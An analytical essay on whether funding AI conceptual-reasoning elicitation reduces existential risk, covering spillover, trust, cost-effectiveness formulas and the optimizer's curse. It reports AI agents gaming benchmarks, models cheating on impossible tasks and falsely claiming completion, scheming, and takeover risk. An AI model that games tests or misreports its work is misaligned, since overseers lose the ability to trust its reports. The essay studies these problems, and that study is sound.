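LMCA avoids the need for a correct answer to a philosophical question by asking only whether an objection is good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Even a perfect judge would score only about 85, because expert ratings are noisy. On the other two tests, the maximum is about 100. The best realistic score on the whole index is then

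> 60% × 85 + 20% × 100 + 20% × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort and token limits, so the remaining 17 points show how far the best current performance is from the ceiling. They don't measure the overhang, which is how much better Opus 5 could do with different prompts or a little more training. Measuring that would require keeping the model fixed, changing the elicitation method, and seeing how far the score rose. The index instead ranks models against one another.

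Limited evidence suggests that simple elicitation helps. Given the team's rating rubric and three rated arguments against a position, a model can rate a new argument fairly accurately. At the start of 2026, Nguyen thought the team was close to building a critic that could write high-quality LessWrong comments. A funder could ask for a blind comparison between this critic and the same model given an ordinary prompt.

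The index also partly measures agreement with one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the LMCA arguments. To check this, the team had four to six experts independently rate about 50 arguments and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. The experts' ratings matched one another more closely than the models' ratings matched theirs, which suggests that the ratings aren't just one person's taste. The experts could still share a school's assumptions about what makes a philosophical argument good.

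A model can also do well on one of these tests without being a good researcher. Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. That is a real achievement, since guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI, but choosing the right answer to a carefully written question is much easier than coming up with a new theory. A model can also be consistent and still be wrong. And so far the index measures only how well models judge arguments, not how well they produce them.

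### Whether alignment needs it more

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers the clearest support for the premise that alignment research depends more on conceptual reasoning than capabilities research does. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. But an alignment researcher can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster to see what it does, and so has to judge how it would act from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or studies of weaker models.

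The LessWrong critic agreed that alignment probably needs more conceptual breakthroughs, but thought the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general. Models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when they can't check an answer. A capabilities team also has to decide which experiment is worth running and what a confusing result means. A model that gets better at judging alignment proposals may get better at those tasks too.

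*Spillover share* here means the fraction of a safety-motivated gain in ability that also speeds up general AI development. The critic expects a large share mainly because techniques tend to generalise. For example, companies trained models to use chain-of-thought reasoning in general, though prompting for it might earlier have seemed a harmless way to help a model with philosophy. Models trained on logic problems have also improved at unrelated mathematics.

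These examples show only that narrow-looking improvements sometimes spread. Chain-of-thought prompting was a general method from the start. Decision theory work that teaches a model to reason about near copies of itself is much narrower, and it is hard to see how it would help a company train a larger model. Teaching a model to judge any argument that has no answer key is closer to what a capabilities team wants. An estimator should expect a lower spillover share for decision theory than for general argument judging, even though the same team works on both.

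Greenblatt and Stastny already make part of this concession. They want to avoid bringing dangerous abilities forward but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. They prefer narrow targets, such as philosophical skill and good judgement. They would consider making AI more useful in general only late in a period of very fast progress, and only if there were no other good way to remove an obstacle to safety work.

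People involved in the conceptual reasoning project have suggested a way to reduce the spillover. A company that keeps its best model private could train its public model to match the private one at safety research. This wouldn't speed up the company's own work, because it already has the stronger model. Outside safety researchers would benefit more. But rival companies could also use the improved public model, so the proposal protects against spillover only if those rivals already have a model as good.

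Another objection is that alignment and capabilities researchers may want the same improvement. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from the idea that catastrophe is most likely to come from AI slop (plausible but poor work that people mistake for a solution) rather than from deliberate scheming. If so, both groups benefit from AIs that make fewer convincing mistakes. This makes the improvement more valuable for safety, but also gives companies a reason to pursue it and increases the spillover into capabilities.

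The available forecasts don't show whether alignment research would speed up as much as capabilities research because, as *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* points out, they treat AI research as a single category. In one of them, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would become three times as fast by 2029, and a group of forecasters with good track records gave 8%.

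One reader of the same work thought alignment might keep up with capabilities research without special help. Future AIs may do well on tasks that take hours but fail at those that take months, and the reader expected this to hold back capabilities research more, because many areas of alignment can still progress through short tasks. The automated researchers' success with half-hour training runs fits this idea. But Chen and colleagues chose failures they could test quickly, and they warn that harder ones may appear only after an AI has worked for days.

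### Whether companies will do it anyway

Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, as companies released more capable models. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to level off near the ceiling around August 2027. If ordinary progress reaches that level within a year, an outside project can bring the improvement forward by at most a year.

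This supports the critic's view that the problem may go away by default, either because larger models reason better or because companies train them to have good research judgement. Commenters on Dai's proposal similarly expected strategic competence to improve along with general ability. Dai's reason for thinking strategy is easier to improve makes this more likely, because companies will probably train strategy if it builds on skills that are easy to train.

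Conceptual reasoning doesn't follow general ability exactly, though. At Anthropic, Meta and Google, the model that does best on many other tests is not the company's best on the index. So there may be some room to improve conceptual reasoning selectively, although the margin of error is large enough to hide small differences between models.

Proponents can also reply that the order of events is what matters, since an improvement that arrives in a year is too late if a more dangerous ability arrives in nine months. Cooper and colleagues note that current training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, which conceptual questions lack. They cite a METR report that found AI agents exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check, but significantly worse than human experts in judgement and reliability.

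Greenblatt and Stastny take a middle position. They expect companies to solve many of the problems that make AI less useful, including any that visibly slow down automated AI research. But companies may neglect tasks where mistakes take years to show or where nobody can check the work, such as choosing an overall strategy for managing AI risk. On this view, philanthropic money is poorly spent on making models follow instructions better, and might be better spent on improving their judgement about hard-to-check strategy.

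The critic noticed a tension in how some proponents defend their projects. When they ask for support, they say the research is very tractable and companies have neglected it. When asked about acceleration, they say companies have already spent billions on AI agents and found all the easy improvements, so a small safety team could hardly add anything. Both claims can't be true if the ability to do messy reasoning overlaps a good deal with the ability to do AI research, because an easy improvement in the first would also be an easy improvement in the second that the companies had missed.

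Someone could reply that companies neglect conceptual reasoning because they can't measure it, not because it is useless to them. This is plausible, but it means the new index could cause spillover, since companies are good at improving whatever they can score. Anthropic helped build the index, and Nguyen had earlier reported that the company was very interested in the team's dataset. The team keeps LMCA private and gives access on request, which limits who can train on it. But if Anthropic doesn't use it to improve its models, much of the intended benefit is also lost.

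The opposite reply is that companies would soon make the same gains anyway. If so, the harm from acceleration is smaller, and by the payback argument some of the lost time may be regained, but the benefit is smaller too. A funder should use the same assumption about what companies would have done when estimating both the harm and the benefit.

### Whether anyone could trust the work

Even if all four premises are true, better conceptual reasoning helps only if people can rely on the AI that does it. The critic thought lack of trust would be a bigger limit than reasoning ability. Current models flatter users and sometimes deceive them, and training may produce worse problems. Dai warns that an AI with bad goals could use better strategic judgement to take over.

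Greenblatt and Stastny set aside most of this problem by assuming that other work has ruled out scheming. They ask what else people would need before handing safety research over to AI. Anyone who uses their argument to justify a grant has to multiply the estimated benefit by the chance that this assumption holds.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI is scheming. People train AIs to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. Later experiments usually expose errors in other fields, but researchers may discover an error in alignment work only after someone has released a dangerous AI.

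The same paper is particularly concerned about combining evidence. Suppose there is initially an even chance that a new AI is scheming, and that ten studies all give reassuring results. Each result would be half as likely if the AI were scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have looked reassuring in any case. The chance of scheming is then

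> (0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

With these invented numbers, one shared mistake leaves the risk about 90 times as high as it appears. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share mistakes, and they can produce so many studies that reviewers struggle to notice when the studies share one.

The automated researchers avoided much of this difficulty because benchmarks measured whether their methods worked, but monitoring still flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method to get a lucky score. As far as Chen and colleagues could tell, none of the methods they reported as best involved cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have had some of the same blind spots in both roles.

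Models are dishonest more often on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These tests are designed to be impossible, so the rates don't apply to normal research. But they show why better reasoning alone isn't enough, because a model that can't solve an alignment problem may say that it has.

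In reply, proponents such as Greenblatt and Stastny point out that alignment, elicitation and capabilities overlap. If a model has the ability to find the flaw in an argument but doesn't use it, getting it to do so solves a small alignment problem as well as a capability one. They also think people can hand over work gradually, for instance by letting AIs do technical research while humans still choose the strategy. An AI that points out flaws in human arguments needs less trust than one that makes the decisions, because a person can often check an objection more easily than find it.

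This last advantage is smaller for the questions that matter most here. Bowkis and colleagues define the hardest tasks as those where human judgement is systematically wrong. On such questions, people may reject a good objection or accept a bad one, however clearly the AI explains it. Splitting a question into parts helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

The critic would rather fund alignment directly, for example by studying how to stop models from behaving differently when they notice a test. A further experiment by Chen and colleagues gives this choice some support. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet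 5 did this without any special work on its conceptual reasoning, but the result only covers failures that an automated audit can detect.

Direct alignment work can also help capabilities research, as the critic acknowledged, because a better-behaved research agent is more useful to a capabilities team. But it improves trust in the model, which is simply assumed in the elicitation proposal. Applicants who want money to improve a model's conceptual reasoning should therefore explain why people will be able to trust the improved model's conclusions on questions they can't check.

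## Putting the overhang argument into numbers

Someone can accept all four premises of the argument for elicitation and still not know whether paying for the work lowers existential risk. That depends on the size of the effects, which one expression can combine:

> net effect = p × m × (t × g − s × h)

| Symbol | Meaning | Part of the argument it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the project succeeds | Models have unused ability, and elicitation can release it |
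| m | Months by which useful AI safety labour arrives earlier | Companies won't release the ability soon enough by themselves |
| t | Chance that people can trust the output | Better reasoning helps only if people can rely on it |
| g | Risk reduction from each month of trusted labour | AI labour would make the world safer |
| s | Spillover share | Alignment needs the ability more than capabilities research does |
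| h | Risk added by each month of lost preparation | Faster AI progress is harmful |

The project also brings dangerous AI forward by s × m months. If s is 0.1 and m is 2, that is about six days.

### An invented example

Suppose p is 0.2, m is 2, t is 0.5, g is 10 basis points and h is 20, the same h as in the earlier acceleration example. In the 2026 adviser's illustration, AI safety nonprofits lowered the risk by 6.7 basis points a month, so a g of 10 makes a month of trusted AI labour worth one and a half times as much. All these numbers are invented. With three values of s, they give

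> s = 0.1: 0.2 × 2 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 0.4 × (5 − 2) = +1.2 basis points
>
> s = 0.25: 0.4 × (5 − 5) = 0
>
> s = 0.5: 0.4 × (5 − 10) = −2 basis points

The chance of success and the number of months change the size of the result but not its sign. Doubling p when s is 0.5 doubles the harm, from 2 basis points to 4. The sign depends on the spillover share and on trust, and the two sides disagree mostly about these.

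This also weakens a common defence of elicitation projects, that a small team could hardly speed up the whole AI industry. If the team is too small to achieve much, p × m is small, and the benefit shrinks in the same proportion as the harm. To argue that the net effect is positive, an applicant needs a reason why the gains would help capabilities research less than they help safety.

A funder still needs p and m to decide whether a project meets the bar. At Linch Zhang's $100 million per basis point, a reduction of 1.2 basis points is worth $120 million. Two months is about 1,460 hours, so each hour is worth about $82,000. An $80,000 grant, roughly what the conceptual reasoning team once raised, would meet the bar if it had a 20% chance of bringing the labour forward by five hours, a claim nobody could check directly.

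### The break-even spillover share

The net effect is zero when

> s = t × g / h

In the example this is 0.25. The premise that alignment needs more conceptual reasoning than capabilities research implies only that s is below 1. If s is 0.5, the project brings safety labour forward twice as far as dangerous AI but still increases the risk. So all four premises of the elicitation argument can be true of a harmful project.

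The break-even share moves a good deal with t and h when g stays at 10:

| Chance that people can trust the output | h = 10 | h = 20 | h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Two people can therefore agree about everything specific to elicitation and still disagree about the grant if one thinks a lost month does twice as much harm as the other does. If Christiano's payback argument reduces h to zero, no amount of spillover would count against the grant.

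The table treats t and h as independent, which isn't quite right. If dangerous AI comes a month sooner, the world may also lose a month of trusted AI labour. Suppose that loss accounts for 5 of the 20 basis points when t is 0.5. If t rises to 1, the 5 becomes 10 and h becomes 25, so the break-even share is 0.4 instead of the table's 0.5. More trust still helps, but by less than the table shows.

### What published measurements suggest about spillover

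The nearest evidence comes from experiments that train a small model on one kind of task and test it on others. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one on maths problems with known answers and the other on ordinary chat requests. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored the chat replies without seeing a correct answer.

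| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, 5,000 prompts | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat, 1,000 prompts | 76.4 | 83.5 | 34.8 |
| Chat, 5,000 prompts | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Maths, then chat | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 |

Chat training improved models' maths 93% as much as maths training did. A project on conceptual reasoning would also train or prompt models on questions with no answer key, so this result suggests that s could be high.

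But most of the improvement in maths came with the first 1,000 chat prompts. Going from 1,000 to 5,000, which also meant more training steps, added 26 points in chat, only 3 in maths and none in programming. The best current models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the later gains are probably the better guide. The last row is closer still to a current model, because the chat training came after the maths training. The chat training then added 19 points in chat, 3.4 in maths and 1.9 in programming, so there was still some spillover, though less. Yin and colleagues tested only small models giving single replies, and trained them on chat requests rather than philosophy.

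Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker, and maths training left the model far behind on chat. This matters for interpreting *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode. Thinking made little difference to how well the models judged arguments. It slightly reduced the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and slightly increased those of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this mode on maths and programming, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

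This finding is more relevant to m than to s, which concerns spillover from conceptual reasoning to everything else. It suggests that companies' usual training may not improve conceptual reasoning quickly. But it is weak evidence even about m, because the models date from 2025 and the generally stronger ones already judged arguments better.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, offer a ready-made ratio that looks a lot like s:

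> transferability = average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in maths

A 14-billion-parameter model trained on maths alone with reinforcement learning had a transferability score of 79.6% for other kinds of reasoning and 29.3% for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. When the model instead learned to imitate worked maths answers with long reasoning, it got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, scoring −41.2%.

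A funder who used 0.796 for s would reject the project in the example. But most of that figure comes from one planning test, on which the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without this test, the published scores give a transferability of about 15%, which is below the break-even share. Another version of the model has a transferability of 741.5%, because it improved only a little in maths but a great deal on the same planning test. An applicant could get almost any value of s by choosing which tests to include.

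Spillover also depends on the skill. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training a model on other subjects improves its maths, programming and science a good deal, but improves its performance on logic puzzles and questions about tables only a little. Scores on harder maths and programming tests also rose much less than scores on easier ones. AI research is probably more like the harder tests, which is a reason to expect less spillover than the averages suggest. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that transfer "varies sharply by source", so using a single s for all elicitation projects would be a mistake.

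Finding counterexamples is one of the skills closest to judging arguments. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), practice at finding them for mathematical claims also made a small model better on four ordinary maths tests. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, not from imitating examples. The model ended up better than it was before any of this training, so reinforcement learning did more than repair damage from earlier imitation training. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that such repair is the main effect of reinforcement learning, which can make it look better than it is in comparisons like this one.

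An applicant who uses only prompts and examples may therefore cause less spillover than one who uses reinforcement learning. But if the applicant publishes a set of rated arguments, a company can use it for reinforcement learning anyway.

Epoch AI has found that models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. The median rank correlation is 0.68 between tests of different kinds and 0.79 between tests of the same kind. These correlations are poor evidence about s, because newer models with more computing power tend to be better at everything. They could be high even if making a model better at philosophy did not make it better at programming.

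### Measuring spillover in a particular project

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to avoid gambling with money and other resources, then looked for side effects. Their tests covered conceptual arguments, decision theory, general knowledge and science. One side effect, a stronger preference for immediate rewards, appeared in all four models. An applicant working on elicitation could run the same kinds of test before and after its own intervention, and add programming and research tasks.

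Broad indexes are too noisy for this purpose. At the break-even share, the project in the example brings dangerous AI forward by half a month. The best score on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 0.6 points every half month. But the 90% range for a single model's score, that of OpenAI's o1, is 2.8 points wide, which is more than two months of progress. Testing one model twice on the same questions would remove some of this noise.

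The same conversion could give m. For example, if scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index rose by 12 points a year, a two-month gain would be two points, which is about the margin of error that Cooper and colleagues report for the best model.

Even a perfect measure of transfer would not be s, because a better test score speeds up AI only if companies use the method and their research needs the ability. Suppose that 80% of the gain transfers, that there is a 50% chance companies adopt the method, and that the ability limits half of their research. Then

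> s = 80% × 50% × 50% = 0.2

This is just below the break-even share in the example, even though transfer is very high. Until someone runs such tests on conceptual reasoning, funders shouldn't accept an estimate of s near zero for a method that improves judgment of arguments in general.

### Where the formula is wrong

Multiplying everything by p implies that a failed project does no harm. A team might fail to improve a model's philosophy and still discover something useful to capabilities researchers. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model that trained on games did poorly at games but improved by 21.8% in algebra. If the spillover in the example happens whether or not the project succeeds, then with s at 0.1

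> net effect = 2 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = −2 basis points

instead of +1.2. The break-even share falls to 0.05, and a higher chance of success can now change the sign.

The chance of success may also be higher for exactly the methods that spill over most. Suppose a project is equally likely to end up with a narrow method or a general one:

| Method | p | s | Net effect (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
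| Narrow | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| General | 0.3 | 0.35 | −1.2 |
| Average of the two net effects | | | −0.3 |
| Formula with average inputs | 0.2 | 0.225 | +0.2 |

Using the average inputs makes a harmful project look mildly good. A grant restricted to the narrow method would be worth funding even though that method is less likely to work.

Spillover also depends on what the team does with its results. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* recommends keeping research secret, or disclosing it carefully, if it also helps capabilities. If publishing a method means an s of 0.4, the net effect is −1.2 basis points. Sharing it only with a few safety teams might reduce s to 0.05 but also reduce g to 4, since fewer people would use it. The net effect is then

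> 0.4 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.05 × 20) = +0.4 basis points

Secrecy makes this project worth doing, but it also gives up more than half of the benefit.

Finally, the formula counts untrustworthy output as worthless, when it could do harm if people act on AI slop. If each month of untrustworthy labour adds 5 basis points of risk, the benefit in the brackets falls from 5 to

> 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

and the break-even share falls from 0.25 to 0.13.

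### What the numbers and the prose each add

The formula is better for finding out what an argument has left out. For example, the claim that alignment needs this ability more is not enough on its own if the break-even share is a quarter. It also helps a funder decide what to measure. More evidence about p is of little use to a funder who doesn't know whether s is 0.1 or 0.5, unless failed projects spill over too.

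Nobody can choose between 0.1 and 0.5 from the formula alone. The reasons for choosing either value are in the written arguments, such as those about the history of chain-of-thought prompting or the proposal to improve only a company's weaker public model. The LessWrong critic said they would change their mind if they saw successful cases of improving a narrow ability by a method that wouldn't work for other abilities. One good case would be more useful than a more precise guess at s, because other teams could copy it.

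The formula also leaves out the order of events, which prose can describe. It gives every month the same value, whereas in the earlier scenario trusted AI labour was valuable because it arrived three months before AI could take over. And it has no term for Wei Dai's hope that an AI with good strategic judgement would help to arrange a pause.

Some reasons that seem impossible to quantify can be fitted into the formula with a little work. Thomas Larsen, who had a Manifund budget to give away, funded the conceptual reasoning team's original proposal on acausal cooperation. He worried that "zero progress is somewhat likely", which corresponds to p, and that the work was "sign uncertain", which corresponds to the bracketed part of the formula. He gave the money partly because he trusted the team to be thoughtful about the trade-offs.

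That trust can be worth a lot if the team would stop after discovering a large spillover. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. A team that carries on regardless has an expected effect of

> (1.2 − 2) / 2 = −0.4 basis points

A team that finds out first, and stops if s is 0.5, has an expected effect of

> (1.2 + 0) / 2 = +0.6 basis points

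## Testing an estimate for error, disagreement and bias

Suppose the team behind the lie-detection test got its figure of five microdooms per million dollars by multiplying four guesses: the chance that the test works, the chance that AI developers adopt it, the chance that a developer acts on a bad result, and the risk at stake when one does. A reviewer without better guesses can still check how far to trust the product, and the quickest check takes only a calculator.

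### How uncertain the product is

The adviser who proposed the future-improvement unit in 2026 also gave a rule for combining uncertainties. Each input gets a factor q, chosen so that there is a 50% chance that the true value lies between the guess divided by q and the guess multiplied by q. If the errors are independent and lognormal (they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), then

> q of the product = e^√(ln² q₁ + ln² q₂ + …)

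When n inputs all have the same q, this simplifies to q^√n. If each of the four guesses is uncertain by a factor of 3, the product is uncertain by a factor of

> 3^√4 = 9

There is then a 50% chance that the test's true value lies between about 0.6 and 45 microdooms per million dollars. The combined error factor is 9, rather than 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, because some guesses will probably be too high and others too low.

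A comparison with another project is less certain still, because both estimates can be wrong. If both are uncertain by a factor of 9, their ratio is uncertain by

> 9^√2 ≈ 22

So if the test looks 22 times as good as its rival, there is a 25% chance that the rival is better. If the test looks twice as good, it has only a 56% chance of being better.

The adviser's own example is more encouraging. With four inputs each uncertain by a factor of 1.3, a lead of 2.1 is enough for 75% confidence. The adviser used "true value" to mean what the estimator would believe about an input after thinking about it for a long time. That makes 1.3 easier to defend, but it leaves out uncertainty that more thinking wouldn't settle, such as what AI companies will do in three years.

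The rule also assumes that the errors are unrelated. An enthusiastic applicant may overrate all four inputs at once, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, the product is uncertain by the full factor of 81. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the factor is about 32. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a set of notes on common mistakes in such estimates, recommends asking which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction, instead of varying the inputs at random. Some worldviews push inputs in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancel. For example, a reviewer who thinks AI companies are careless should lower the chance that they adopt the test but raise the risk at stake.

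A reviewer should also ask whether the inputs are medians or means. For a lognormal input with a q of 3, the mean is 3.8 times the median, so the mean of the product is about 200 times the product of the medians. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk needs the mean. But most of that factor of 200 comes from extreme values, some of them impossible, such as a probability above 100%. An estimate that clears the bar only because of these values should not count as clearing it.

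Whether an estimate with a ninefold uncertainty is useful depends on the decision. A project estimated at five microdooms per million dollars has a 69% chance of meeting Linch Zhang's bar of one, and a project estimated at 500 has a 97% chance. The rule also shows which inputs to investigate. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other three by 1.3, the product is uncertain by a factor of 10.5. Learning the other three exactly would only reduce this to 10, so the reviewer should spend the time on the most uncertain input.

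### Whether another estimator gets a similar answer

All of this relies on the estimator's own view of how wrong they might be. A reviewer can test that view by asking someone else for an estimate, or by asking the same person again in a different way.

Nuño Sempere did both in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), for which six researchers, including Zhang, each spent an hour or two valuing 15 pieces of research. These ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

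The researchers largely agreed on how to rank the works, but not on how much more valuable one was than another. One researcher rated the best work about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. For another, the range was 12.6 orders, or about four trillion times. The average range was 7.6 orders.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's comparisons along a chain of neighbouring works implied that the top work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as the bottom one, but the researcher put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Another took particular care to be consistent, but still gave one pair of works a ratio of 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

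Some of the spread may be real, since the works were so different. The researcher with the widest range defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. But this is also a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and multiplying the three numbers assumes that the issue's lesser importance and the smaller number of new points each separately cut a reader's gain by a factor of 1,000.

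Sempere's later experiment, which also produced the GovAI estimate, used the nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. Six people took part, mostly for two or three hours each. They valued the grants with the same app, now giving ranges instead of single numbers. They also built a tree in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and then compared the reference grants with a larger one. In many cases, the two methods gave a participant 90% intervals for the same grant that didn't overlap. This should happen very rarely if the intervals are well calibrated, so they were far too narrow.

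After an hour of discussion, the group mostly agreed. On a scale where all the grants together are worth about 100, the final 90% intervals for the GovAI grant were

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180

All six intervals include the values from 48 to 54. This overlap is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because an interval from 0.1 to 1,000 would overlap with almost anything. Sempere had also given everyone a summary of the grants that included his own opinions, and he accepted that social pressure might have made their answers converge. He suggested asking a separate group to value the same grants independently and checking whether its answers matched.

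The obvious reply to all this disagreement is to average it away. If six people make independent errors, each by a factor of 9, the geometric mean of their estimates is uncertain by only

> 9^(1/√6) ≈ 2.5

A similar approach can combine one person's inconsistent answers. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022), Jonas Moss treats a person's comparisons between pairs of items as statistical data and uses them to estimate a value for each item. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, and people who read the same forums and know the same grantees share many of them.

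It is more useful to find out why people disagree, because a disagreement may come from a fact that only one person knows. One of Sempere's participants proposed that everyone first rate the projects alone, then discuss the largest differences, then rate them again. The same participant warned that this works less well if some people are more persuasive, or more easily persuaded, than others. Keeping the original ratings lets the reviewer see how much the discussion changed them. The grants experiment took Sempere and the participants between 20 and 40 hours in all, or roughly three to five hours per grant. That much time is justified for a grant of $2 million but not for one of $7,000.

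### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

A funder with 30 estimates will probably look most closely at the highest one. That estimate is likely to be too high even if every estimator is unbiased, because an upward error helps an estimate rank first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

In their simplest example, which the EA Forum's page on the *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options each have a true value of zero. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 options, the highest is about two standard deviations too high, as Luke Muehlhauser noted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. If estimates for AI safety projects have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the best-looking of 30 equally good projects will typically look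 about 100 times as good as it is.

The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen option disappoints by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally gave 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation. They reported in a 2007 correction that the disappointment is substantially larger than they first thought and shrinks more slowly as the options move apart.

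The usual remedy is to combine the estimate with a *prior*, which is what the reviewer believed about the project before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a new restaurant, with three online reviews averaging 5 stars, to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. A beer-rating site he cited applies the same reasoning by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. With that formula, the new restaurant would score 4.0 and the older one 4.7.

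Cost-effectiveness estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used standard deviations instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, then

> adjusted estimate = (prior / s² + estimate / e²) / (1 / s² + 1 / e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is that of the error in the estimate. On a log10 scale, 1x (the 2026 adviser's reference rate) is 0 and 100x is 2. Suppose the reviewer's prior centres on 1x with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an applicant claims 100x with a standard deviation of 1. Then

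> (0 / 0.25 + 2 / 1) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) = 2 / 5 = 0.4
>
> 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5x

The adjustment has reduced a claim of 100x to 2.5x. People who debated the optimizer's curse online often objected that such an adjustment only reduces surprise. If it lowers every estimate by the same rule, the ranking and the choice stay the same.

The adjustment can still change whether the best project meets the bar. It also changes the ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others, a point that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes in reply to this objection. Suppose a second applicant claims only 10x, but with a standard deviation of 0.25. The adjusted estimate is

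> (1 / 0.0625) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.0625) = 16 / 20 = 0.8
>
> 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3x

The project with the more modest claim now ranks higher. These figures are medians, but the means, 4.3x and 7.2x, give the same order. A funder who simply picks the highest estimate will tend to choose the project it understands least. In the forum discussion of Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a commenter raised this problem about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people, because the value of the research is much more uncertain.

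The weak point is the prior. Here is what happens to the claim of 100x, still with an error of 1, as the prior becomes wider:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3x |
| 0.5 | 2.5x |
| 1 | 10x |
| 2 | 40x |

Karnofsky admitted he didn't know the right prior for charities. A reviewer could compare a deworming charity with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and there were no good figures for any of them. He preferred to rely on intuition and say so, because a formula can leave out much of what a person knows. He also objected to the common habit of multiplying a doubtful estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the size of the discount doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate is.

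A funder with many estimates can do a little better than intuition. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which learns the prior from the whole group of options. In its simplest form,

> variance of the estimates = variance of the true values + variance of the errors

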